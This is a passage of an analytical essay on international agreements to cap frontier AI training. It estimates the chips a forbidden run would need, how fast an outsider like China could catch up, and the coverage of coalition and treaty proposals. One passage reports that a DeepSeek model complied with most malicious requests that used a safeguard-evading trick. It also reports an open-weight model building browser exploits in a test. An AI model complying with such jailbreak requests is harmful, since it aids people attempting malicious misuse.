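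Suppliers have somewhat more control over lithography machines than over finished chips, because the machines need spare parts and regular servicing. A coalition that withheld these could gradually reduce the output of an outsider's foundries.

Outsiders can also stock up if they see restrictions coming. In the last months of 2024, before American controls on high-bandwidth memory took effect, Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of it. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million in December. Epoch AI estimates that the stockpile was enough for 1 to 2 million Huawei chips, and it lasted into 2026. A treaty that restricted chip sales only after enough states had ratified it could give outsiders years to stockpile, so supplier states would need to impose their export controls before the treaty took effect.

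## What could be trained with the computing power left outside

A coalition's coverage matters because outsiders could train AI models with the computing power it doesn't cover. One calculation estimates how many chips a forbidden training run needs, which limits how much computing power the coalition can leave outside. Another estimates how long an outsider would take to reach the coalition's present level. Neither calculation comes from a published study. Both are simple arithmetic on rough estimates, so the assumptions matter more than the exact figures.

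### How many chips a forbidden run needs

On the same assumptions as before (a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s per H100, of which developers get 40 per cent), one chip running for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, delivers

10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP

Dividing the size of a run by this number gives the number of chips the run needs. The costs in the table assume $500,000 for 16 H100s, the 2025 price in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The shares use two totals for the world's stock, the 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025, from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and 50 million, a plausible total for the end of 2026.

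| Size of run | H100-equivalents for 100 days | Cost of chips | Share of 20 million | Share of 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | $9 million | 0.0015% | 0.0006% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | $900 million | 0.15% | 0.06% |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 145,000 | $4.5 billion | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | $9 billion | 1.5% | 0.6% |

If outsiders could put all their chips into one training run, an agreement to prevent runs of 10^27 FLOP could leave out at most 1.5 per cent of the 2025 chip stock. To prevent runs of 10^24 FLOP, the cap in the MIRI team's draft treaty, it could leave out only about a thousandth of one per cent. No treaty could use a coverage threshold that fine, because chip counts are too uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate for Google alone has a range of 1.4 million chips, almost 5,000 times as many as a 10^24 FLOP run would need.

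The chip counts could easily be off by a factor of two. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures H100-equivalents in 8-bit arithmetic, a coarser number format in which an H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 operations per second. Epoch AI understands that major developers now widely train this way, which would halve the number of chips needed. Training for 200 days instead of 100 would halve it again. But buyers take months to install new chips, and only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million were probably running at the end of 2025. A run of 10^27 FLOP needs 1.8 to 2.4 per cent of the chips that were running.

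Frontier developers already work at the upper end of the table. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. It also finds that frontier training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest runs of late 2026 would be near 5 × 10^27 FLOP. They may well be smaller, since growth has been uneven. GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. At the lower end, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which fewer than 1,200 H100s could do in 100 days.

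The share of the world's computing power that a coalition can safely leave outside also shrinks every year, because the total stock grows and algorithmic progress (better training methods and data) reduces the FLOP needed for a given capability. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year and the FLOP needed fall to a third, the safe share falls by a factor of 7.5 (2.5 × 3). A coalition that could safely leave out 1.5 per cent at first could leave out 0.2 per cent a year later and 0.03 per cent the year after. Even if all chipmaking stopped, algorithmic progress at this rate would still cut the safe share to a third each year.

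### How long an outsider needs to catch up

Let r be the coalition's computing power divided by the outsider's, g the factor by which the outsider's computing power grows each year, and a the yearly factor of algorithmic progress. After t years, the outsider can do (g × a)^t times as much as it can now. It reaches the coalition's present level when that equals r, so

t = ln(r)/ln(g × a)

The United States hosts 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China about 10 per cent, so the ratio r is 7.2. If China's computing power grows by a factor of 2.5 a year (g) and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3 (a), China would need about one year to be able to train what the United States can train now. Without algorithmic progress, it would need about 2.2 years.

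The formula assumes that coalition members stop scaling up, as they might under a training cap. If they instead kept scaling up at the same pace as the outsider, the outsider would stay about a year behind. In practice, the leaders are scaling up faster. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If American computing power quadrupled in a year while China's grew 2.5-fold, r would rise to 11.5 and China would be almost 15 months behind.

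Estimates of g depend on the period and on whose chips they cover. The figure of 2.5 is the growth in chips sold each quarter since 2024. The world's total stock has grown faster, about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. An outsider that can't import chips would have a lower g. With only its own production in 2026, China would have a g of about 1.55.

The value of a is much less certain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of about 3 to 4. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The value is hard to estimate because researchers know the training compute of few recent models, and developers can tune models to do well on the tests used to compare them. The small open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3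 but scores far higher on a standard test, which implies progress of 2 to 5 times a year, lower than Epoch AI's best guess.

The highest estimate, from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, is about 60× per year. It measures how fast the minimum compute needed for a given capability falls after a model first reaches it. Outsiders would be trying to match capabilities that existing models have, so this kind of estimate may suit the formula best. But the 60× depends on subjective weights for different capability levels, and the median across levels was 16×.

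The table shows how many months an outsider needs when r is 7.2.

| Outsider's yearly growth in computing power | a = 1 | a = 2 | a = 3 | a = 10 | a = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new chips (g = 1) | Never | 34 | 22 | 10 | 6 |
| China's own production in 2026 (g = 1.55) | 54 | 21 | 15 | 9 | 5 |
| World chip sales since 2024 (g = 2.5) | 26 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| World stock since 2022 (g = 3.3) | 20 | 13 | 10 | 7 | 5 |

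Cutting China off from foreign chips (a fall in g from 2.5 to 1.55) more than doubles the time if algorithms don't improve. It adds three to four months if a is 3, and about one month if a is 10. On these numbers, a chip embargo alone adds little delay while algorithms keep improving, which is one reason the MIRI team's draft would also restrict research on algorithms.

However, the table probably overstates how fast an outsider with few chips could catch up, because some algorithmic gains depend on large training runs. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Those runs were tiny, so the pattern may not hold at the frontier. If it does, an embargo would lower a as well as g, and would be more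 effective than the table suggests.

### Testing the coalitions

The results below come from applying the two calculations to the coalitions whose coverage was estimated by location. They use the 2025 stock of 20 million, with g = 2.5 and a = 3.

| Coalition | H100-equivalents outside | Largest outsider | Run it could complete in 100 days | Time to reach the coalition's present level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
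| United States alone | 5.6 million | China, 2 million | 7 × 10^27 FLOP | 12 months |
| Core allies | 2–5.6 million | China, 2 million | 7 × 10^27 FLOP | 12–13 months |
| Core allies and partner hosts | 2–5.6 million | China, 2 million | 7 × 10^27 FLOP | 12–13 months |
| Core allies, partner hosts and China | 0–3.6 million | Unknown (here 1% of the world total, or 200,000) | 7 × 10^26 FLOP | 26–27 months |

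No coalition without China could rule out even a run of 10^27 FLOP, because China has seven times as many chips as such a run needs. This is also true if chips are counted by owner, because the chips that Chinese companies own legally, about 1 million H100-equivalents, could still complete 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP. On that count, however, China would need 16 or 17 months to catch up.

Adding every ally and partner host to the United States lengthens the catch-up time by at most one month, since r rises only from 7.2 to 9. These states matter more as suppliers and as places from which chips could leak. McGuire considers a scenario in which the United States sells China three million H200s in 2026, which is more computing power than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Adding those chips to the 2025 stock would cut r to 2.9 and the catch-up time to about six months. A coalition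 that kept selling advanced chips to China would therefore lose far more time than it could gain by recruiting every partner host.

Once China joins the coalition, the result depends on how the other 18 per cent of the world's computing power is divided among states, and nobody has published those shares in enough detail. Ruling out a 10^27 FLOP training run would require that no outsider have more than about 1.5 per cent. An outsider with just 1 per cent would have enough chips to repeat the largest known training run. The MIRI team guesses that a halt by the United States and China would last a couple of years before someone else caught up. This fits the formula reasonably well, since with these values of g and a, a two-year wait corresponds to an outsider with 1.5 to 1.8 per cent.

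Outsiders would also have trouble adding compute if both powers belonged. In September 2026, Huawei shelved its plans to sell AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). With China in the coalition, no outsider would have a large AI chip industry of its own, and g for outsiders could fall close to 1.

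Hidden chips are harder to deal with. Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the chips smuggled into China is 290,000 H100-equivalents, which is also the number needed for a training run of 10^27 FLOP. But the smuggled chips are spread among many separate buyers, and a training run needs chips that work together.

### The largest cluster outside

During training, chips constantly exchange results, which is fastest within one site. Developers can link several sites, but this requires very fast connections and usually slows training somewhat. The largest cluster outside a coalition is therefore a better guide to the immediate danger than the outsiders' total computing power.

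*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had about 113,000 chips in three buildings that appeared to be running. Together these chips equal about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye used satellite images of the rooftop cooling equipment to work out how much power the buildings could handle, then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. Of the other Chinese sites they examined closely, only two probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

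In 100 days, Horinger could complete about 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP, a little over half the compute used to train Grok 4. China's total stock could in theory complete 25 times as much. Horinger alone could exceed a cap of 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks, but would need nearly a year for a run of 10^27 FLOP. Colossus 2, with about 14 times the capacity, could do the larger run in less than a month.

These times may be too short for Chinese hardware. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, so developers may get much less than 40 per cent of peak speed. At 20 per cent, Horinger would need ten weeks to reach 10^26 FLOP, which would not stop a patient developer. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim to have trained a model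 with a trillion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on 50,000 Chinese chips. If those chips were as powerful as the Ascend 910C, the main type at Horinger, they could pass 10^26 FLOP in about eleven weeks at 40 per cent of peak speed.

China's clusters will also grow. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Horinger site will reach 104,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028. According to Gerke's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*, DeepSeek plans a much larger, gigawatt-scale cluster of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. Horinger's next building should use the same chip. At the density Epoch AI projects for that building, a gigawatt would hold about 270,000 H100-equivalents, almost enough for 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. That would take more than 550,000 chips, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only 320,000 950DTs in 2026, so DeepSeek is unlikely to fill such a site soon.

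Developers could build a big cluster faster with foreign chips. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong. If someone installed them together, they could complete 10^27 FLOP in seven weeks. Inspectors would therefore have to watch stockpiles and empty buildings with enough power to run the chips, as well as working data centres.

Cluster size offers no such protection if the cap is very low. The 290 chips needed for a run of 10^24 FLOP fit in one room, and Horinger has the equivalent of about 280 times as many. A treaty with a cap that low would have to control small groups of chips directly. The MIRI team's draft allows at most 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored sites, which would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

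### Why the observed gap is shorter

The best Chinese models trail American ones by seven to nine months, while the formula gives a lag of one year when a is 3. Faster algorithmic progress could explain the difference. With r at 7.2 and g at 2.5, a nine-month lag implies that a is about 6, and a seven-month lag implies about 12. Both values are well within Epoch AI's range. Another possible reason is that followers know which methods worked and can skip the leaders' failed experiments.

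The national ratio may also be the wrong one to use, because no single American developer uses 72 per cent of the world's computing power. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic probably had a little over 1 million. China had about 2 million. If the Chinese government had pooled every chip in the country, it would have had more computing power than OpenAI, and the formula would have given no lag.

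That comparison is already out of date. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, which would bring it to nearly 7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, compared with about 3 million in China. The formula then gives a fully pooled Chinese project a lag of about five months. The top five American developers have about ten times as much computing power as the top five Chinese ones, which implies a longer lag of 14 months between separate companies. China's actual lag falls between these two figures, although its companies have not pooled their chips. An agreement that left China outside would give Beijing a strong reason to pool them, so the coalition might have less time than today's lag suggests.

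Outsiders can get some capabilities without a large training run of their own. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters), anyone with enough hardware can run it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, can also save a lot of computing power. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's abilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. Copying mainly helps outsiders approach a level that already exists, so they would have nothing better to copy from a coalition that stopped advancing.

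### Skill, data and the risk of interference

A frontier developer needs experienced researchers and data as well as chips. The calculations treat every H100-equivalent as equally dangerous, but a Gulf state with 200,000 of them and few experienced researchers is much further from the frontier than a Chinese company with half as many. Such a state might need years to build a team, unless it hired one from abroad. It would also have to pay for data. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data and simulated training tasks. For most outsiders other than China, the formula therefore probably underestimates how much time members would have.

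Outsiders would also have to take chips away from other work, such as running experiments before a large training run and serving customers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that demand for running models is growing much faster than the capacity to run them. Better hardware has eased the shortage somewhat. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew almost twice as fast as its raw computing power. A company would lose revenue by moving most of its chips to training, but a government that believed it was in a race might order it to do so.

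The members' response could matter more than any of these limits. An outsider that expected the sanctions or sabotage in the MIRI team's plan might never start a training run, but such threats work only if members discover the run in time. By the formula, they would have about a year in China's case, and a run of 10^27 FLOP at a site like Horinger would draw around 170 megawatts for most of that time. A run of 10^24 FLOP on 290 chips would use less power than many factories and could finish before members started looking for it.

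## What proposed and signed AI agreements require

China has enough AI chips to exceed a training cap by itself, and the United States has far more. Some drafters of AI agreements therefore want both countries as founding members. Others want the United States and its allies to act first and negotiate with China later, and still others would start with lighter duties for any willing state. Governments have signed several AI pacts, but none caps training.

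### Both powers as founders

The MIRI team's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have an Executive Council govern the coalition. The United States and China would be the council's only members at first, though other states with power or leverage over AI could join. The team wants a small council partly because fewer governments would then have to agree to each change, such as lowering the training cap, which they may need to do as algorithms improve.

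The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires the coalition to approve and monitor any run between 10^22 and 10^24. Developers have already released models above the limit, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A run at the limit needs so few chips that the team focuses on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the world total. The coalition's intelligence and police agencies would therefore search for existing chips, using supply records, power consumption, whistleblowers and inspections.

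The case for two founders is that neither the United States nor China would accept such a cap unless the other did. The MIRI team expects each government to assume that the other is hiding chips, so the draft does not rely on owners to declare them and lets each government use its own intelligence services to check the other. Other countries would also have to join eventually, and these two governments have the most influence over them. Most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both.

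In a later essay, the MIRI Technical Governance Team describes how the founders could get other countries to join. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes. The founders would pay for much of the early monitoring, because its cost might otherwise deter small countries. Countries outside the coalition would lose access to chips, and members would refuse to import their AI services. Like Nordhaus's climate tariff, the import ban would hurt outsiders more as more markets joined. The chip ban would work best if China joined. If the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies, the team thinks no outsider could realistically make state-of-the-art AI hardware. It also names Taiwan and the Netherlands as key participants.

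The same essay argues that even an agreement with wide membership could fail if a state believed it could build superintelligence before anyone stopped it. Members who doubted that they could stop that state might then abandon the agreement and race as well. The coalition's stability would therefore depend on both its size and whether members believed it could enforce the cap.

This fear also explains the harsh terms for leaving. A departing state would have 12 months to help disable its large chip clusters, and the coalition could still act against it afterwards if it raced to build superintelligence. Governments would probably more readily accept the four-month notice period that Finke recommends, which would not require them to disable any chips. The MIRI terms would also be hardest to enforce against the two founders, the United States and China, since no other member could make either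 of them dismantle its data centres.

An earlier draft gave the United States and China much less control. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which If Anyone Builds It published to accompany a 2025 book on superintelligence by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, proposes a council of 15. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have reserved seats, and the treaty's members would elect the other ten for two-year terms. Each council member would have one vote, and a majority could order an inspection. Eight council members could therefore send inspectors into American or Chinese data centres even if both governments objected.

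That council would reflect the balance of power in 1945 better than it reflects control over AI. Britain, France and Russia would have permanent seats. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, which control important stages of chipmaking, would have to win election, and Taiwan might not be able to join at all. The later draft fits the distribution of chips better and is more likely to appeal to Washington and Beijing, but every other state would have to accept rules that those two rivals could rewrite between themselves.

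Finke assumes that the members would be the NATO states and China. That coalition would include the two largest holders of computing power and, through the Netherlands, the only maker of EUV machines. But it would leave out Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, and with them the main producers of advanced processors and high-bandwidth memory. Including those three would add little computing power but would close most of the gap in chipmaking. Finke expects members to press the remaining states to sign.

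The main objection to basing a cap on these two powers is that neither government wants one. The MIRI team accepts that in mid-2025 neither was worried enough to halt AI development, and lists the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of its plan. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump played down calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins".

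The team replies that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be enough to change leaders' minds once they understand it. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how large the risk is. A government that put the risk far lower could accept all the calculations about chips and still refuse to sign.

### Democracies first

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants developers to slow down without stopping. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

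- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that its own employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law makes such coordination difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Although China enters only at the third step, it limits the second. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises the argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers, because Chinese projects could overtake them if they slowed by more.

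This plan is attractive because it could start without a treaty. The three highest-ranked developers are all American, so one government could bind them, and American companies own about 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Amodei thinks even one or two extra years of safety work could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. Evaluators inside companies would also gain experience that treaty inspectors would later need.

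The American lead is currently seven to nine months, less than the year or two Amodei hopes for. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) proposes to lengthen it to 12 to 24 months by tightening US controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and acting against the distillation of American models. Anthropic cites a study that found such controls could give America about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

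A ratio of 11 is roughly consistent with Anthropic's target. The catch-up formula then gives a lead of about 14 months if China's computing power keeps growing as fast as world chip sales, and about 19 months if China has only its own production. Both figures assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If the true rate is tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the lead would be nine or ten months.

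Amodei's essay and Anthropic's paper come from the same company but have different aims. The essay proposes slowing the leaders to contain risk. The paper, published four months earlier, proposes keeping democracies ahead in model capabilities, domestic use and sales abroad. It sets no universal limit on capabilities.

Anthropic argues that a longer lead would make AI safer. In a close race, companies might release models without testing them properly, and governments might avoid regulation for fear of falling behind. It also cites evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests that used a common trick for evading safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

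These are reasons to care who leads, but they do not show that a lead would contain the danger. American companies might use a longer lead to build stronger models instead of working on safety. The tests also cover misuse by customers, and provide little evidence about whether either country's developers could control a far more capable system.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy likewise want a democratic coalition to stay ahead, and accept that it cannot indefinitely stop authoritarian states from developing powerful AI. They propose that coalition members approve one another's data centres faster, work together on safety research and adopt common rules for reporting incidents. They want a larger share of data-centre construction to take place in democracies, but do not call for faster construction overall.

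Their own figures show that choosing members by political system would be awkward. They estimate that a large AI data centre takes about 22 months to build in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany, so a coalition of democracies alone would leave out one of the fastest builders. South Korea has no major AI cluster known to be running, but the coalition would need its memory chips.

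The plans differ in what their members promise and in what they are for.

| Plan | Who starts | Main commitment | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | United States and China | No training run above 10^24 FLOP | Prevent superintelligence |
| If Anyone Builds It | Any states, under a 15-seat council | No training run above 10^24 FLOP | Prevent superintelligence |
| Finke | NATO states and China (assumed) | A cap that members raise in stages | Limit AI until it is safer |
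| Amodei | American companies, then democracies | Outside evaluators and a slower pace | Reduce risk while keeping a lead |
| Anthropic | United States and its allies | Tighter controls on chips and distillation | Keep a lead of 12–24 months |
| Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy | Democracies | Joint investment and shared safety research | Keep a lead |

Amodei's plan and Anthropic's are hard to combine because both rely on the democracies' lead over China. Anthropic thinks talks with China would go best when the United States has a large advantage. If American companies used that advantage to slow down and gain time for safety work, they would be nearly level with China by the time serious talks began.

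Export controls could ease the conflict by slowing China as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Amodei backs three export-control bills and thinks the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. But controls on new chips would take time to lengthen the American lead.

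In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, objects that no achievable lead is long enough. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an international deal. Lifland argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China still seemed determined to race, the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing.

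That sequence would give negotiators very little time. The MIRI team estimates that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, whereas the talks on the nuclear test ban took more than two years. A pause might still persuade Beijing to negotiate, because it would require a sacrifice from the United States that a speech does not, but it would also leave the United States with less to offer.

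How much of the American lead a slowdown uses up depends on the rule adopted. Amodei's second essay suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers use a much stronger model to help build the next one. In Lifland's model, this rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small. It delays the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that these figures are very uncertain, but both delays are shorter than the current American lead. The United States could therefore adopt the waiting period without China, but not a slowdown of many years.

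A longer lead might also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that China might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI if it thought American companies were close to a decisive advantage. A plan to strengthen the coalition could then lead to the loss of Taiwan, which makes most of its chips. Bauschard also asks what a lead consists of, since a country can have the best model and still be behind in factories, drones or electricity. The relevant lead for a training cap is in the ability to build more capable models, though a different kind of lead could matter for military power.

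### Beijing's reply

China's government read Amodei's first essay mainly as a plan to hold China back. In the essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines to make them, and to act against smuggling and the remote use of data centres abroad. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI". A foreign ministry spokesman said that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global governance of AI. The state-run Global Times wrote of a "Cold War playbook".

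Chinese commentators also questioned Amodei's motives. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, and People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) made a similar charge. Anthropic would gain if its Chinese rivals had fewer chips, which is a reason to examine its claims about China closely. But that interest does not make the claims false or affect how many chips a forbidden training run needs.

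A more serious criticism is that the plan calls for China's cooperation while trying to weaken the country. In comments to the Associated Press, Lizzi Lee, an analyst at the Asia Society Policy Institute, asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States were also denying China the chips for frontier AI. In the participation models' terms, the plan penalises China for being outside the coalition without specifying what it would gain by joining. Nordhaus's tariff worked because a country could escape it by adopting the carbon price.

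A treaty could offer China the same kind of exit. The MIRI draft would let members keep and use AI chips under supervision, so China might accept inspectors in return for the right to buy chips. This would answer Lee's question, but if China later left, it would have far more computing power than if the other members had never sold it chips. The offer would be safe for them only if they could disable those chips remotely or were sure of noticing a breach early.

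Chinese leaders support some forms of AI governance. The head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, and President Xi Jinping has called for a global governance framework among countries of the Global South. Before Trump and Xi met in September 2026, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for American Progress, urged the two governments to discuss slowing AI development together and suggested that they start by defining urgent safety concerns and sharing research. The White House then announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

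### Starting with whoever is willing

Another approach is to begin with light duties and make them stricter as membership grows. Scholefield and colleagues propose their own conditional treaty in the review of treaty proposals cited earlier. Above a set amount of training compute, developers would have to accept audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

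The condition makes the treaty easier to join. A state that signs an outright cap gives up large training runs immediately, while one that signs a conditional treaty gives up only those that fail an audit. Audits are also useful at low coverage. By the time a pause became necessary, members would already have inspectors and agreed methods.

The MIRI team also accepts that its full agreement is politically impossible for now. It describes a staged version that starts with transparency and confidence-building measures, as arms control agreements often have, and ends with the cap.

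But a conditional treaty would only postpone the hardest decision, since it would need almost the same coverage as a cap on the day its condition was met. Members would know this in advance and might press their auditors to find the risk acceptable. A staged agreement can gain members while it requires little of them and lose them when it requires more, as happened in Nordhaus's simulations when the carbon price rose from $50 to $100.

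Delaying the cap also carries risks. If Anyone Builds It advises against small first steps, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer in time. The MIRI team adds that if someone trained a dangerous model before the cap took effect, members would have to control its use as well as the training of new models, which would require more intrusive inspections. A later start would also leave more chips to find. Early steps therefore help most if they include the slow work of locating chips before the cap begins.

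Middle powers, meaning states other than the United States and China with some economic or technological weight, could start such an agreement themselves, but they have little computing power to contribute. The European Union has less than 5 per cent of the world total, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy. All the large AI data centres publicly reported in Europe appear to have less computing power combined than one site Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana.

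The middle powers' strength is in chipmaking. If Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan acted together, they could cut off most of the supply of new AI chips to both superpowers. No other group of middle powers could put comparable pressure on the United States.

A coalition of middle powers would have difficulty using its control over the chip supply against the United States. The United States could keep training on the chips it already has. It could also retaliate, because American companies supply many of the tools that Asian factories use, ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in California, and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on American military support. The coalition might slow the growth of computing power for a few years, or make its supply conditional on safety inspections, but it could not impose a cap on an unwilling United States.

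Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy suggest a milder form of leverage. They argue that hosts of even a single-digit percentage of the world's computing power could do real harm if they could credibly threaten to take it offline. This might give a group of host states some influence over safety rules, but it would not stop the largest developers, which could move their training elsewhere.

### What governments have signed

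The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is the most formal AI agreement that governments have signed. It opened for signature in September 2024, and its first signatories included the United States, Britain, the European Union and Israel. Japan and Canada signed in 2025. It takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

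This rule does not require any AI capacity. Andorra, Iceland, Moldova, Norway and San Marino all signed on the first day, and their five ratifications would be enough, although none of them has a frontier developer or a critical stage of chipmaking. The United States, which does have frontier developers, has also signed, but it is not bound to carry out the treaty until it ratifies.

The convention would not limit frontier training even if fully ratified. It requires members to assess and reduce the risks AI poses to human rights and democracy. It exempts national defence, lets members exempt activities that protect national security, and mostly leaves out research and development on systems not yet in use. Governments may also choose how to apply its principles to private companies. A low threshold is reasonable for these duties but would make little sense for a training cap.

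Pax Silica is an American-led pact on chip supply chains. Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia, Israel and Singapore were among its first signatories in December 2025, and Qatar, the UAE and India joined early in 2026. Together with the United States, these countries have the leading chip designers, nearly all production of high-bandwidth memory and many of the most important toolmakers. They also include one of the main partner countries that host AI compute. The Netherlands, home of ASML, and Taiwan, home of TSMC, took part in the first meeting but did not sign the declaration there.

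The Pax Silica declaration is a political statement, not a treaty. It commits its signatories to cooperate on secure supplies of minerals, chips and energy, but does not restrict what AI models they may train. A further declaration followed in San Francisco in November 2026, and the United States warned its partners to choose sides. Such pressure could help the suppliers act together against China, as nuclear suppliers did against buyers who refused inspections. But the nuclear suppliers offered to sell to any buyer who accepted their safety conditions. Pax Silica aims to secure its members' supply chains, so it serves plans to keep a lead more directly than plans to contain risk.

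In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai, and presented it largely as a way to share the benefits of AI with developing countries. China would bring about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power and the strongest developers outside the United States. Developing countries would add many members but few chips. The proposal did not include a cap on training, and such a cap would not work without the United States.

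The November 2026 Paris Call for AI Safety and Security comes closer to frontier safety. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

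The Paris Call covers much more of the frontier when coverage is counted by developer than by state. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three leading developers, signed it, although their government did not. The alerts could be useful because these two companies would be among the first to see new kinds of failure. But a company can drop a voluntary promise when a competitor gets ahead, and Google, the third leading developer, did not sign, though it owns more AI computing power than anyone else.

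| Arrangement | AI capacity behind it | What it does about frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Large only if the United States ratifies | Sets duties on human rights and democracy, with no cap |
| Pax Silica | American chip design, Korean memory, American and Japanese tools | Promotes secure supply chains, with no duty on training |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, as proposed | China's chips and developers | Promotes cooperation, with no cap |
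| Paris Call | OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but few chips on signatory states' territory | Promises voluntary testing and incident alerts |
| US–China hotline | About 82 per cent of computing power by location, and nearly all frontier developers | Provides for incident reports only |

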